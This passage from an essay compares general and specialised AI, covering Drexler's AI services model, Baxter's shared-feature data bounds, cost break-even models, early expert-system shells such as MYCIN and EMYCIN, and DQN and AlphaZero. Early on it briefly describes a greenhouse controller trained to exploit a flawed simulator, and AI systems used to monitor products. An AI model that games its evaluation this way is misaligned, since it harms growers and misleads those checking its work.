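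After that, the generator has to test the winner on cases that the product can't exploit. If the simulator wrongly treats wet leaves as harmless, training may produce a controller that saves gas by keeping the vents shut. The simulator would score this controller highly, and the mistake would be discovered only when real plants went mouldy. A sensible grower would hold back one greenhouse and one season's records from the generator and have somebody else do the scoring. Drexler suggests using other AI systems of similar ability to criticise a product during development and monitor it afterwards.

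The product also has to be affordable to run. The grower may want to keep the controller on a cheap computer in the boiler room, so that the crop doesn't depend on an internet connection on a freezing night. The generator might distil a large controller into a small one, but this takes extra work and may make it somewhat less accurate.

The controller will need revision once it is in use, because its original training won't match the greenhouse if the grower plants a new variety or replaces the lamps. Pooling experience from many greenhouses would help, and Drexler adds that a system could ask a person when it predicts that people will care about a decision but can't predict what they would approve of. Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills as it learns new ones. Clune's group eliminated such forgetting in small networks on simple problems,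 and later reported progress on a sequence of 600 tasks.

Finally, the generator should reuse what it learned in earlier domains, so that it doesn't start from nothing in a new one such as mushroom farming. Drexler's design system stores its designs in a shared, indexed library. A library is most useful for knowledge that somebody can write down, but trained weights can carry over other knowledge too.

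Researchers now test AI agents on several of these jobs together. People can do some of the jobs themselves, so a partial generator may be useful long before a complete one exists.

### How much data a shared core can save

Baxter (2011; first published in 2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how much learning related tasks together can reduce the data needed for each. An ordinary learner receives one task and a fixed set of candidate rules. Baxter's learner learns this set, its inductive bias, from many tasks drawn at random from a population of related tasks. It looks for a set that contains a good rule for nearly every task in the population.

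In his main example, all the tasks share a network with W weights, which turns each input into k numbers called features. Each task then has about k weights of its own for combining the features. If n tasks are learned together to a fixed accuracy, the number of examples that suffices for each task grows roughly as

m ≈ k + W/n.

The examples for each task have to determine that task's own k weights, while the examples for all n tasks jointly determine the W shared ones. For W = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the formula gives:

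| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Total examples | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 101,000,000 | 1,000,100,000,000 |

A thousand tasks together need only about 10% more data than one task alone. This comparison is relative, and the actual amounts of data could be much larger because the full formula includes a factor that roughly quadruples each time the user halves the permitted gap between training error and error on new cases.

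The formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient, which doesn't by itself prove that separate learners need more. An earlier Bayesian version of the theory, posted online as *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019), states this limitation. Baxter later removed much of the doubt for one type of network, whose units give only yes-or-no outputs. He proved that with substantially fewer examples than his formula requires, any learning algorithm will fail on some set of n tasks.

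Most tasks that customers bring to a generator will be new to it. Once the shared network is good, a new task needs only about k examples, which is 100 here. But Baxter's guarantee for new tasks also requires the number of training tasks to be roughly proportional to W. Here that means something like a million kinds of greenhouse, which is more than any generator will have worked on.

This requirement is probably far too pessimistic. Baxter describes an experiment in which a network learned features from 400 Japanese characters, and those features were good enough to classify about 2,600 others. The features contained several hundred thousand weights, so the formula would have required vastly more than 400 characters. Baxter also could not prove that so many tasks are ever necessary.

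The more serious limitation is that new tasks have to come from the same population as the old ones. This holds for Japanese characters and may roughly hold for tomatoes, peppers and cucumbers. But the theory does not guarantee that a generator trained on greenhouse tasks will need less data for X-rays, and nobody can draw a random sample of everything that future customers will request. Even within one population, the guarantee applies only to the average. If the best available rules have an average error of 2% across tasks, as many as a tenth of the tasks could still have an error of 20% or more.

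Sharing saves nothing if the builder already knows the right features, because then there are no shared weights to learn. In the Bayesian paper, learning several tasks together likewise has no advantage when the learner already knows the true probabilities of the different tasks.

Baxter's bound never gets worse as the number of tasks grows, but it limits only the gap between performance in training and performance on new cases, so it doesn't rule out interference between tasks. If the tasks need conflicting features, the shared network may do badly in training and equally badly on new cases. The builder could add more shared weights to accommodate the conflict, but this would raise the amount of data required. Baxter also leaves out computing time, so his formula covers only part of what training requires.

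### What a composite system requires

Builders of a composite system don't have to search for a shared core, but they must cover the tasks people bring, coordinate the specialists, and handle tasks nobody foresaw.

Drexler's comprehensive AI services model is the most developed account of how the specialised route could work. He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together. Each service is a tile covering part of that space, with larger tiles for broader services and gaps where no service can yet do the tasks. He expects many fairly narrow services because much specialised knowledge is only loosely connected. For example, organic chemists and financial managers can learn and work in parallel, and merging their daily tasks would bring little benefit.

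The number of specialised systems could still be very large. If each crop needed its own greenhouse controller, 20 crops would require 20 controllers. If controllers also had to be trained separately for each of ten climates and five heating systems, 1,000 would be needed. A builder who wanted to avoid paying for them all would try to make one controller work across many of these combinations, and that controller would be a modest generalist.

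Drexler suggests matching tasks to services by representing both as lists of numbers, with each task close to the services that perform it well. These lists can be searched quickly. He cites a method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million entries in about a millisecond. It is probably harder to make the numbers reflect the details that matter, such as whether a heating controller relies on a steady supply of cheap gas.

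When people know the tasks in advance, a lookup table can be enough to coordinate specialised models. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a bank of robot-control models, trained on different subsets of 100 tasks, with a fixed table that assigns a model to each task. The table doesn't cover tasks outside those 100. The bank succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 27.2% for a single model trained on all 100 tasks. Some of the improvement came from selecting the best saved version of each model and the best settings for running it, so it isn't clear how much was due to specialisation.

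Adding specialist models to a system does not always improve it. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026), a study of how to choose models for systems that combine several, found that specialists typically did no better than comparable generalists in the specialists' own domains. A builder therefore has to check that each specialist is better at its task than existing general models.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one domain. A small general model would divide each request among the relevant experts. To evaluate a new drug, it might consult legal and biochemistry experts, which would reconcile their findings. An organisation could replace one expert without retraining the others. Since only the relevant experts would run, the team expects the energy used per answer to fall by orders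 of magnitude, and hopes that some societies could run on phones. These are projections for a proposed design, so they are weaker evidence than measurements of a working society.

Belova and colleagues also think that training a small model on text from one domain is not enough, because the model may learn the vocabulary and facts without learning to reason about them. They would give each expert an explicit structure, such as a formal language or a knowledge graph (a network of facts and the relations between them), and use it to generate training exercises. Mathematics already has formal languages in which a computer can check every step. Greenhouse growing has nothing so complete, so somebody would have to build the structure before training the expert. This work would have to be repeated for many domains, and the projected energy savings do not account for it.

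Coordination also becomes harder when one job needs several specialists. Suppose a job passes through five specialists, each right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the job succeeds about 77% of the time. Checks between the specialists could raise this figure. Specialists can also give conflicting advice. In the greenhouse, one system might recommend opening the vents to prevent mould while another recommends closing them to save gas. To choose well, the coordinator needs the price of gas and an estimate of the damage the mould would do.

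Clune thinks people underestimate how hard it is to combine hand-built parts into a general AI. The parts can be combined in many ways, a part may work well with some parts but not others, and engineers may struggle to find a fault among hundreds of opaque components. He also thinks the work might take a large team years or decades, like the Apollo programme, whereas research institutions mostly reward small teams for frequent papers. But he was discussing the parts of a single mind, such as memory and attention. Finished products with clearly separate jobs should be easier to combine, at least until their jobs begin to overlap.

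To fill gaps, such as recognising a new tomato virus, Drexler relies on a second layer of broader, slower services that develop other services. If no existing service can do a task, the request goes to a system that trains a new specialist, and the first user has to wait and pay for the data and computing. A third layer of research systems, broader and more expensive still, looks for new architectures, training methods and datasets. A composite system that can handle unforeseen tasks therefore has to include a system that creates new specialists, or a team of people who do the same work.

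### Does a generator have to be general?

Drexler doesn't think general intelligence has to reside in a single agent. He expects AI development services to delegate to narrower services, some recommending architectures and others selecting algorithms. Some existing software is also widely useful despite its narrow ability. A compiler, for example, turns source code into machine instructions, and it can compile a chess program without being able to play chess.

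The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), accepts much of Drexler's forecast. He thinks AI services will probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he expects unified systems to eventually outcompete AI services, partly because many complex tasks are hard to split into separate parts. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep updating his overall impression of them, and he couldn't see how one service could maintain that impression while another wrote the essay.

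Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, building a single system that has them may be more efficient. If this system could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do, it wouldn't need continual retraining and would look more like an AGI than a service. He also thinks that an overseer that combines modules to perform new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. He guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer could also be made of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well such an arrangement could compete with a unified system.

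Ngo accepts that an AGI might have internal modules. He objects to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does, because systems that learn their own internal divisions already tend to perform better. This is a good reason to expect some tightly connected tasks to end up inside one model. The argument is weaker for tasks such as designing a greenhouse controller and testing it, where keeping the tester separate has an obvious benefit.

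How general a generator must be seems to depend on the task. Searching through designs and shrinking a trained model involve similar steps for tomatoes and X-rays, so narrow tools could probably do both. But turning a request into a score, judging whether a simulator is realistic and designing a test that a product can't pass by exploiting loopholes all require knowledge of the domain. The generator can be narrow if people supply this knowledge, but if it has to serve any customer without help, some part of it must have a little knowledge of nearly everything. Ngo seems to be right about this.

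The generator could still be less skilled than the systems it produces. Designing a good test requires the knowledge that wet leaves encourage mould, but not the ability to adjust the vents every few minutes. Language models now provide much of this broad knowledge. By 2023, Drexler had acknowledged that he hadn't expected a single technology to provide services as different as translation, answering medical questions and writing code. He thought this considerably weakened his argument that a unified general system would be more complex than a set of services, though he still saw specialisation in how developers adapt such models to particular tasks.

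### When a shared core pays for itself

Drexler wrote his 2019 report before it was common to train one very large model and adapt it to many tasks. Readers could easily get the impression from it that developers would train a new system from scratch for each job, and that automation would spread gradually from the cheapest jobs to the most expensive. Critics have since objected that training each system separately would be extremely wasteful if most of the training could be shared.

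Suppose that building a separate system costs C per task. Alternatively, a developer can spend F on a shared core and then c on adapting it to each task. For n tasks, the totals are

separate systems: nC
shared core: F + nc

If c is smaller than C, the two totals are equal at n = F/(C − c) tasks, and the core has the lower total for any larger n.

For example, suppose that a separate system costs $1 trillion per task, while a shared core costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The break-even point is 999/(1,000 − 1), or one task, so the core is much cheaper for two. If the tasks have less in common and each adaptation costs $700 billion, the break-even point is 999/(1,000 − 700), or about 3.3 tasks.

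| Tasks | Separate systems | Core, $1 billion per adaptation | Core, $700 billion per adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 4 | $4 trillion | $1.003 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $71 trillion |

The core is cheaper for 100 tasks in both cases, but the pace of automation differs greatly. With cheap adaptation, the developer has nothing to sell until it has spent nearly $1 trillion, after which another trillion pays for 1,000 tasks. That would be a much larger jump than Robin Hanson expects from AI. With expensive adaptation, another trillion pays for fewer than two tasks, and the core always saves less than 30% compared with separate systems. The case with cheap adaptation exaggerates how sudden automation would be, because real developers release a series of increasingly general models and can sell each one.

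The argument therefore depends on how small c is. One of Drexler's examples shows that it can be very small for closely related tasks. Google researchers trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages with 278 million weights, the same number as a network for one pair. Its performance was "reasonably close" to that of the best single-pair networks. Twelve separate networks of that size would have had more than 3.3 billion weights. But all 12 tasks were translation, so this result doesn't show how easily a translation network could be adapted to a very different task.

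For a generator, F is the cost of building it and c is the cost of producing one specialist, including the data and the tests. Sharing reduces some of these costs much more than others. If a reliable test of the greenhouse controller requires a full growing season, a better core may reduce the number of failed attempts, but it can't shorten each test. The value of c also varies by task. Once a developer has paid for the core, it makes sense to adapt it for tasks where this is cheaper than building a separate system, and to build separate systems for the rest.

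A composite system costs more than nC because it also needs a coordinator, which costs K, and a connection to each specialist, which costs j. The total is K + n(C + j), so expensive coordination makes a shared core more attractive. But a fault in a shared core may spread to every system derived from it, while separately built systems are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. Very few firms can raise the money for an expensive core, so those that do may charge customers well above its cost.

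### When a specialist pays for itself in use

Running costs can make a specialised system preferable even after a developer has built a general one. Drexler points out that developers can spread the cost of training over any number of copies and uses, so the training cost per use may become tiny. The cost of running a model, however, recurs with every use. Belova and colleagues say that running models has replaced training as the main use of energy in heavily used AI products, partly because models that reason at length use far more computation per query.

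Suppose that a general model can already do a task, and that producing a smaller specialist from it would cost S. If the specialist saves s per use and customers use it N times, specialising pays when

S < s × N.

For example, suppose the general model costs 1 cent per decision, and a distilled greenhouse controller costs $50,000 to produce and 0.1 cents per decision. The controller saves 0.9 cents per decision, so it pays for itself after about 5.6 million decisions. One greenhouse that needs a decision every five minutes needs about 105,000 a year, so it would take 53 years to recover the cost. A firm that supplied 1,000 such greenhouses would recover it in less than three weeks.

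These figures assume that the two models are equally good. If the small controller makes one extra mistake in every 10,000 decisions, and each mistake costs $100, that adds an average of 1 cent per decision, more than the entire saving. Experiments on distillation have measured how much cheaper small models can be and how much accuracy they lose. But a specialist that makes fewer mistakes than the general model may be worth building even if it is no cheaper to run.

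The saving can shrink after the developer has paid for the specialist. If the price of the general model falls from 1 cent to 0.2 cents, the controller saves only 0.1 cents per decision and needs 50 million decisions to recover its cost. The developer may also have to repeat the work when a better general model appears or the task changes. Goldfeder and colleagues expect users to switch to better-matched models when the ones they have are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate in the domains that matter. This pressure probably favours specialists for stable tasks that people perform millions of times, but it favours a general model for a request that comes up twice a year, because nobody would recover the cost of building a specialist for it.

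## Early attempts at a general core: problem solvers and expert-system shells, 1957–1990

Between 1957 and 1990, several research groups each built a single reasoning program and tried to use it as the basis for systems in many fields. They hoped to build the core once and then add each field with little extra work. Because people wrote nearly all the knowledge by hand, these attempts show how much work a new field takes when the core can reason about it but can't learn it from data.

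### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They had already written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic, and now wanted a program whose method was not tied to one subject. They were also doing psychology, and Newell had worked steadily since the autumn of 1955 towards understanding the human mind by simulating it on a computer, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024). *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of GPS.

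GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and searched for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, GPS made removing the obstacle a new goal and handled it the same way.

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a large, a medium and a small disk are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the large disk is on A and should be on C. GPS can't move it until the other two disks are out of the way on peg B, and the medium disk can't go there while the small one is on top of it. GPS therefore moves the small disk to C, the medium disk to B, and the small disk from C to B. Now it can move the large disk to C. The most important difference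 left is that the medium disk is on B, underneath the small one. GPS moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C and the small disk to C, solving the puzzle in seven moves.

The method isn't specific to disks, but a person had to specify how GPS should describe a situation, which moves the rules allow, which moves reduce which differences, and which differences matter most. GPS relied heavily on that last ranking. If the small disk's position came first, GPS would begin by moving that disk to C, its final place, and would then have to move it off again before either of the other disks could get there.

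George Ernst and Newell reported the fullest test of the program's range in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They tried it on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, theorems in logic, simple sentence parsing, and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. The variety was impressive for one program, though the problems were small. Ernst and Newell wanted to know whether GPS could handle each task at all, and didn't claim that it would beat a program written specifically for that task.

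They traced much of the difficulty to the way GPS represented problems. A representation had to be general enough to express many tasks but specific enough for the program to detect differences and apply actions. These requirements conflicted, so extending GPS to a new kind of task could mean reworking the core as well as describing the task. GPS also needed a clearly defined goal and a definite list of actions, which many practical problems lack. It learned nothing from one task that would help with another, so a user who had described the Tower of Hanoi to it would have had to start again for integration.

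### DENDRAL, MYCIN and the knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to think that the search for a powerful general method was mostly a mistake. In 1965 he and his colleagues Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan had started work on DENDRAL, a program to help chemists work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules and records the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL infers likely pieces of the original molecule from this data, generates the possible structures that fit those pieces, predicts the spectrum each would produce, and ranks them by how well the predictions match the real spectrum.

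Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) describes DENDRAL as both very general and very narrow. Its generator could handle any kind of molecule, and no chemist could match it at listing the structures that satisfied a set of constraints. But when DENDRAL also had to interpret instrument data, it rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules for which it had specialists' rules.

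In one case, DENDRAL's knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the team added nuclear magnetic resonance data and a simple theory for interpreting it, only the correct structure remained. Feigenbaum reports dozens of similar results. Some of the improvement must have come from the extra data, though, and not just from knowing how to interpret it.

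Edward Feigenbaum concluded that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from specialist knowledge, and only very secondarily from the generality and power of its reasoning method. Researchers often call this the knowledge principle. He and his colleagues had supported it in 1971 by observing that people transfer skill poorly between specialities, so a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

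DENDRAL's record is good evidence that knowledge matters, but weaker evidence that the method matters little. Over nine years, chemists extended the knowledge base smoothly with only one major reprogramming effort, which the team undertook because the old generator couldn't handle molecules with rings. Adding more rules about how molecules break up would not have fixed that limitation in the method.

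MYCIN, which grew out of Edward Shortliffe's doctoral thesis at Stanford, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs to treat them. It stored medical knowledge as if-then rules. Under one rule, if a blood culture from a patient with weakened defences contained rod-shaped bacteria that didn't retain a standard stain, then the organism was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with a certainty of 0.6.

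MYCIN works backwards from the question. To identify an organism, it finds the rules with conclusions about organisms and checks whether their conditions hold. If a condition is unknown, it looks for other rules that could establish it, and if no rule can, it prompts the doctor for the information. Nothing in this procedure is specific to medicine, so it seemed possible to keep the procedure and replace the rules.

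### Taking the medicine out of MYCIN

Bill van Melle, another member of the Stanford group, tried this in the autumn of 1974. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* recounts how he took a repair manual for a 1975 Pontiac and wrote fifteen rules for diagnosing faults in the car's horn. MYCIN's reasoning procedure handled them. The test was easy because the horn problem didn't need most of MYCIN's machinery for weighing uncertain evidence. It also exposed a few places where the programmers had made the general code specific to medicine, for instance by using "organism" to mean "cause".

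The general part became EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", which people could fill with rules for other subjects. Programs of this kind later became known as expert-system shells. EMYCIN kept MYCIN's rule language, its backward reasoning and its ability to explain its conclusions. The group then concentrated on making rules easier to enter and debug. They also rebuilt MYCIN inside EMYCIN, which served as a check that they hadn't removed anything essential.

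An example in EMYCIN's manual shows how little knowledge an empty shell contains. The author creates an adviser for business problems whose only rule is that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees should use a large computer. When the author enters IBM with ten million employees, the adviser recommends a large computer. Asked later about Stanford's inventory, it can't conclude anything because it has no rule about inventories.

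In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore recorded the work that went into two more serious systems. SACON helped engineers choose settings for a complicated program that simulated stresses in structures such as aircraft wings. CLOT was a prototype that diagnosed bleeding disorders. Feigenbaum gave comparable figures for the work on the first version of PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests.

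| System | Rules people had to write | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| PUFF, first version | 55 | Under 50 hours with the expert, plus under 20 person-weeks of engineering |
| SACON | 170 | About two person-months to formulate the knowledge, and about as long again to implement and test it |
| CLOT | About 60 | About 60 person-hours, over three days |

SACON was the best test of whether the core was general, because wings have little to do with infections. Bennett and Engelmore found traces of medicine in only a few places, mainly in the wording of questions and advice, and none of the main features needed significant reprogramming. SACON didn't use the machinery for uncertain evidence. This suggests that a core can include more than any one specialist system needs without much extra work for the people building those systems.

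Encoding the knowledge was slower. SACON's rules took about four hours each on average, and each further rule took about two. CLOT's took about one hour each. EMYCIN's tools had improved by then, but that probably explains only part of the difference. CLOT was also a return to medicine, and its knowledge came from a third-year medical student and hadn't been refined by an expert. Bennett and Engelmore guessed that refinement would go faster once the basic structure was in place, but they hadn't been able to test this.

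Much of the effort went into conversation between the expert and the engineer. The expert had to learn what EMYCIN could represent, and the engineer had to learn the main ideas of the expert's field, before they chose a small part of it to cover. Some of the biggest advances on SACON came when the engineer "played EMYCIN", asking the expert for rules in the order the program would have needed them. EMYCIN itself could conduct only a small fraction of these exchanges. Of the jobs a generator would have to do, EMYCIN handled running the specialist and some of the checking. People still had to define the task, find the knowledge and judge the results.

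### PUFF in daily use

PUFF went further than most related systems, because a hospital used it every day. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983), in *PUFF*, explain that doctors at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco had for several years wanted a program to interpret breathing tests, but had struggled to write their criteria as a straightforward algorithm. They found if-then rules much easier, and a small experimental system was working within a few months.

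The team adjusted PUFF on 107 past cases until its expert was satisfied, then tested it unchanged on 144 new ones. PUFF's diagnoses matched its expert's 96% of the time and those of a doctor from another medical centre 89% of the time. The two doctors' diagnoses matched 92% of the time. Diagnoses counted as matching if they differed by no more than one grade of severity, except that "normal" and "mild" did not count as a match. By this fairly generous standard, PUFF was close to the level of a second doctor. It probably reproduced some of its expert's personal habits, which would explain why its diagnoses matched his more often than the other doctor's did.

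The hospital's version, however, no longer contained EMYCIN. EMYCIN ran on a research computer at Stanford and required users to answer questions one by one, whereas the hospital already had the test results in a computer and wanted a report immediately. The team therefore rewrote the rules as ordinary procedures in the programming language BASIC, which ran on the hospital's own machine and which its staff could maintain. This version grew to 400 rules, from 64 in the EMYCIN version, and had interpreted over 4,000 cases by 1983. But the two versions became incompatible, and changes to one were sometimes difficult to make in the other. The common core had made PUFF easier to build, but improvements to the core no longer reached the hospital's version automatically.

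The team had also chosen the task carefully. The necessary data came from the patient's history and a single laboratory, the doctors tended to use the same phrases across reports, and the staff already liked using computers. Interpreting the tests required little knowledge outside lung medicine, whereas MYCIN's patients often had related diseases that its rules didn't cover. PUFF's success is therefore good evidence that EMYCIN could produce a useful specialist in a favourable field, but that field isn't representative of those that customers might bring.

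EMYCIN's range was also narrower than the variety of its subjects makes it look. Its systems dealt with car horns, lungs and aircraft wings, but each one took a description of a problem and selected advice or a diagnosis from possibilities that people had listed in advance. SACON, for example, chose among 36 types of analysis. Such tasks are common and valuable, but they are very different from controlling a machine from moment to moment or inventing a new design.

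Some of MYCIN's general knowledge about how to conduct a diagnosis was embedded in its medical rules, where it was hard to reuse. A rule about alcoholism, for example, might first check the patient's age to avoid asking whether a small child drinks. Anyone who replaced the medical rules with rules about engines would lose this kind of strategy and have to write it again. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, rebuilt the system for teaching and put its diagnostic strategy in a separate set of rules that didn't depend on the subject. EMYCIN could therefore have saved its users more work if its builders had divided general from specific knowledge differently.

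Companies sold many shells in the 1980s, but the results fell short of expectations. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) argued for a more realistic view, observing that expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus and were generally less broad and flexible than human experts. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN group credited MYCIN's success mainly to its flexibility, but in hindsight they saw many kinds of inflexibility in both MYCIN and EMYCIN. Keeping the rules up to date also took work. Even PUFF's builders found that changing one rule sometimes affected others unexpectedly, and commercial systems could have thousands of rules.

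### Soar and McCarthy's diagnosis

Newell had meanwhile kept working on generality. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, he grew more concerned about the inflexibility of GPS and its sister programs, and in the last decade of his life he concentrated on a new system, Soar. He described it with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in *SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence* (1987).

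Soar combines a general problem solver with a way of learning from its own work. Its knowledge consists of rules, and when they don't determine what to do next, it sets up a subgoal to decide, often by searching through the options. It then stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. Suppose Soar is solving a puzzle and can't choose between two moves. It explores both, finds that one leads to a dead end, and stores a rule against that move when the same relevant features are present. It can then skip the search when those features recur, even in a somewhat different position.

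The team tried Soar on classic puzzles and also used it to rebuild part of R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its customers' computers. Soar was an advance on GPS because the same architecture could solve a problem slowly with little knowledge or quickly with a lot. But people still had to describe each new task and its possible actions. Chunking mostly made Soar faster at problems it could already solve. People had to supply facts such as which circuit boards fitted into which cabinets, because Soar couldn't find them by searching.

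Work on Soar continued after Newell died in 1992, but the wider research programme was fading by then. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, writes that Newell and Simon's approach dominated the study of problem solving for over three decades, but that problem solving stopped driving research on complex thought in the early 1990s. Ohlsson was writing about psychology, where a theory also has to explain how people think, so this decline doesn't show that general architectures had failed as engineering.

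In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), which grew out of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that it had been obvious since at least 1958 that AI programs lacked generality. One symptom he gave was that a small addition to what a program could do often forced its programmers to rewrite it, starting with the data structures.

PUFF illustrates his point. Doctors accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged, and most of their corrections added a comparison with the patient's earlier visits. A doctor could write that comparison in a few seconds, but PUFF couldn't because its designers had given it no way to represent more than one visit.

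McCarthy credited GPS with being the first program to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the subject. He thought it failed as a general problem solver because problems don't usually take the form of turning one expression into another, and because most useful knowledge doesn't consist of rules for doing so. In his view, the central problem was to find a language for common-sense knowledge, so that any program could use the same database of facts about, for instance, moving objects or buying and selling. PUFF and SACON shared a way of reasoning but hardly any facts. A database like McCarthy's could have reduced the work of building each new specialised system, but only after someone had filled it with facts.

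### Acquiring the knowledge by learning

It was much easier to reuse the reasoning methods of GPS and EMYCIN on new tasks than to acquire the knowledge those tasks required. Very few of these projects tried to build a common core that learned from data, so their results don't show that such a core could never acquire the knowledge for itself. Feigenbaum's principle concerns what makes a program perform well, and it is compatible with any way of getting the knowledge into the machine.

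Feigenbaum's own group had a system that learned some of its rules. He calls knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building such programs, and the group tried to automate it with META-DENDRAL. The program examined the spectra of molecules with known structures and looked for rules describing how they broke apart. It started with the most general possible rule and made it gradually more specific, following only the versions that the evidence supported. It then merged redundant rules and adjusted the rest to remove counterexamples.

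In some tests, META-DENDRAL rediscovered rules that the group had obtained from experts. It also found rules for several families of ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists hadn't fully worked out. Experts judged these rules excellent, and a major chemistry journal published a paper on them. By 1977 the group was applying a version of the program to nuclear magnetic resonance.

META-DENDRAL was still far from a general learning algorithm. Its programmers had built in a description of molecules as atoms joined by bonds, and a language for stating how the bonds break. This gave it a strong inductive bias that suited chemistry, but to make it learn about lungs, someone would have had to design a different description. It did show that even in the 1970s, a program could acquire expert knowledge without people writing the rules by hand.

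A trained network can absorb much of its knowledge from examples, so the hours per rule recorded for SACON and CLOT are a poor guide to how much work it takes to derive a specialist from one. Rich Sutton later argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods able to exploit more computing power eventually beat those built on human knowledge. But learning would not have removed all the human work from these projects. SACON's builders would still have had to decide which structural problems it should cover, and PUFF's evaluation would still have needed a doctor who had taken no part in building it.

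## General learning methods from game players to pretrained language models

The builders of expert systems reused a reasoning program and wrote each field's knowledge by hand. In the 2010s, researchers instead reused a learning algorithm, and a new network learned each task from data or practice. By the early 2020s they were also reusing the trained weights, so one network could perform many tasks. Most of the landmark results date from before 2025, and newer systems have surpassed them but still rely on the same ideas.

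### A new network for every Atari game

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, describes the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers tested it on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. DQN received the screen image and the score, and could press the console's buttons. Nobody told it which shapes were enemies or what a ball does when it hits a wall.

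The network took in the last four pictures and gave each possible action a number, its estimate of the points that would follow if the program took that action and then played well. After each action, training moved the estimate towards

points just won + 0.99 × (best estimate for the next picture).

Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 5, the move wins 1 point, and the highest estimate for the next move is 6. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so training raises the estimate of 5 slightly. Over many repetitions, credit for a point spreads back to the earlier moves that made it possible. The program also stored recent experience and trained on random samples from it, which stopped it from learning only about what had just happened.

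DQN outscored the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games, it reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. Its worst game was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb down ladders and get past a skull before earning any points. Random button-pressing almost never gets that far, so the program had no rewards to learn from and scored zero.

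DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each one. This produced 49 specialised systems, and a network trained on *Breakout* had learned nothing about *Pong*. The team chose the settings by trying them on five of the games, so the other 44 were a fair test of a procedure fixed in advance. Each network needed about 38 days' worth of play, whereas the human tester practised each game for about two hours.

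Using the same settings for every game had a drawback. Atari games award points on very different scales, so the team counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This kept training stable across games, but it also meant that a 10-point gain counted the same as a 1,000-point one. A person adapting the method to a single game would probably have removed this restriction. Five years later, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger set, but it needed vastly more play and still trained a separate network for each game.

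### What AlphaZero did without

DeepMind's Go programs show more clearly how much human knowledge a learning system can do without. In the first, AlphaGo, one neural network learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. A second network estimated who was winning. AlphaGo used both networks in a search that looked ahead, and also played some games quickly to the end with a move-picker based on hand-designed Go patterns. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

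AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used no human games. Its single network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The network began with random weights, so its first guesses were useless, but a search that looks ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training taught the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, and the improved network then guided the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

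AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, again with a separate network for each game. This directly tested a general algorithm against specialist programs that people had refined for years. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

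| System | Knowledge it no longer needed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Most hand-written rules for judging a position | Human games, hand-designed Go features, the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-designed features | The rules, a network shaped like a board, the fact that a rotated Go position is equivalent |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The equivalence of rotated positions | The rules, a board-shaped network, a way of encoding each game's moves |
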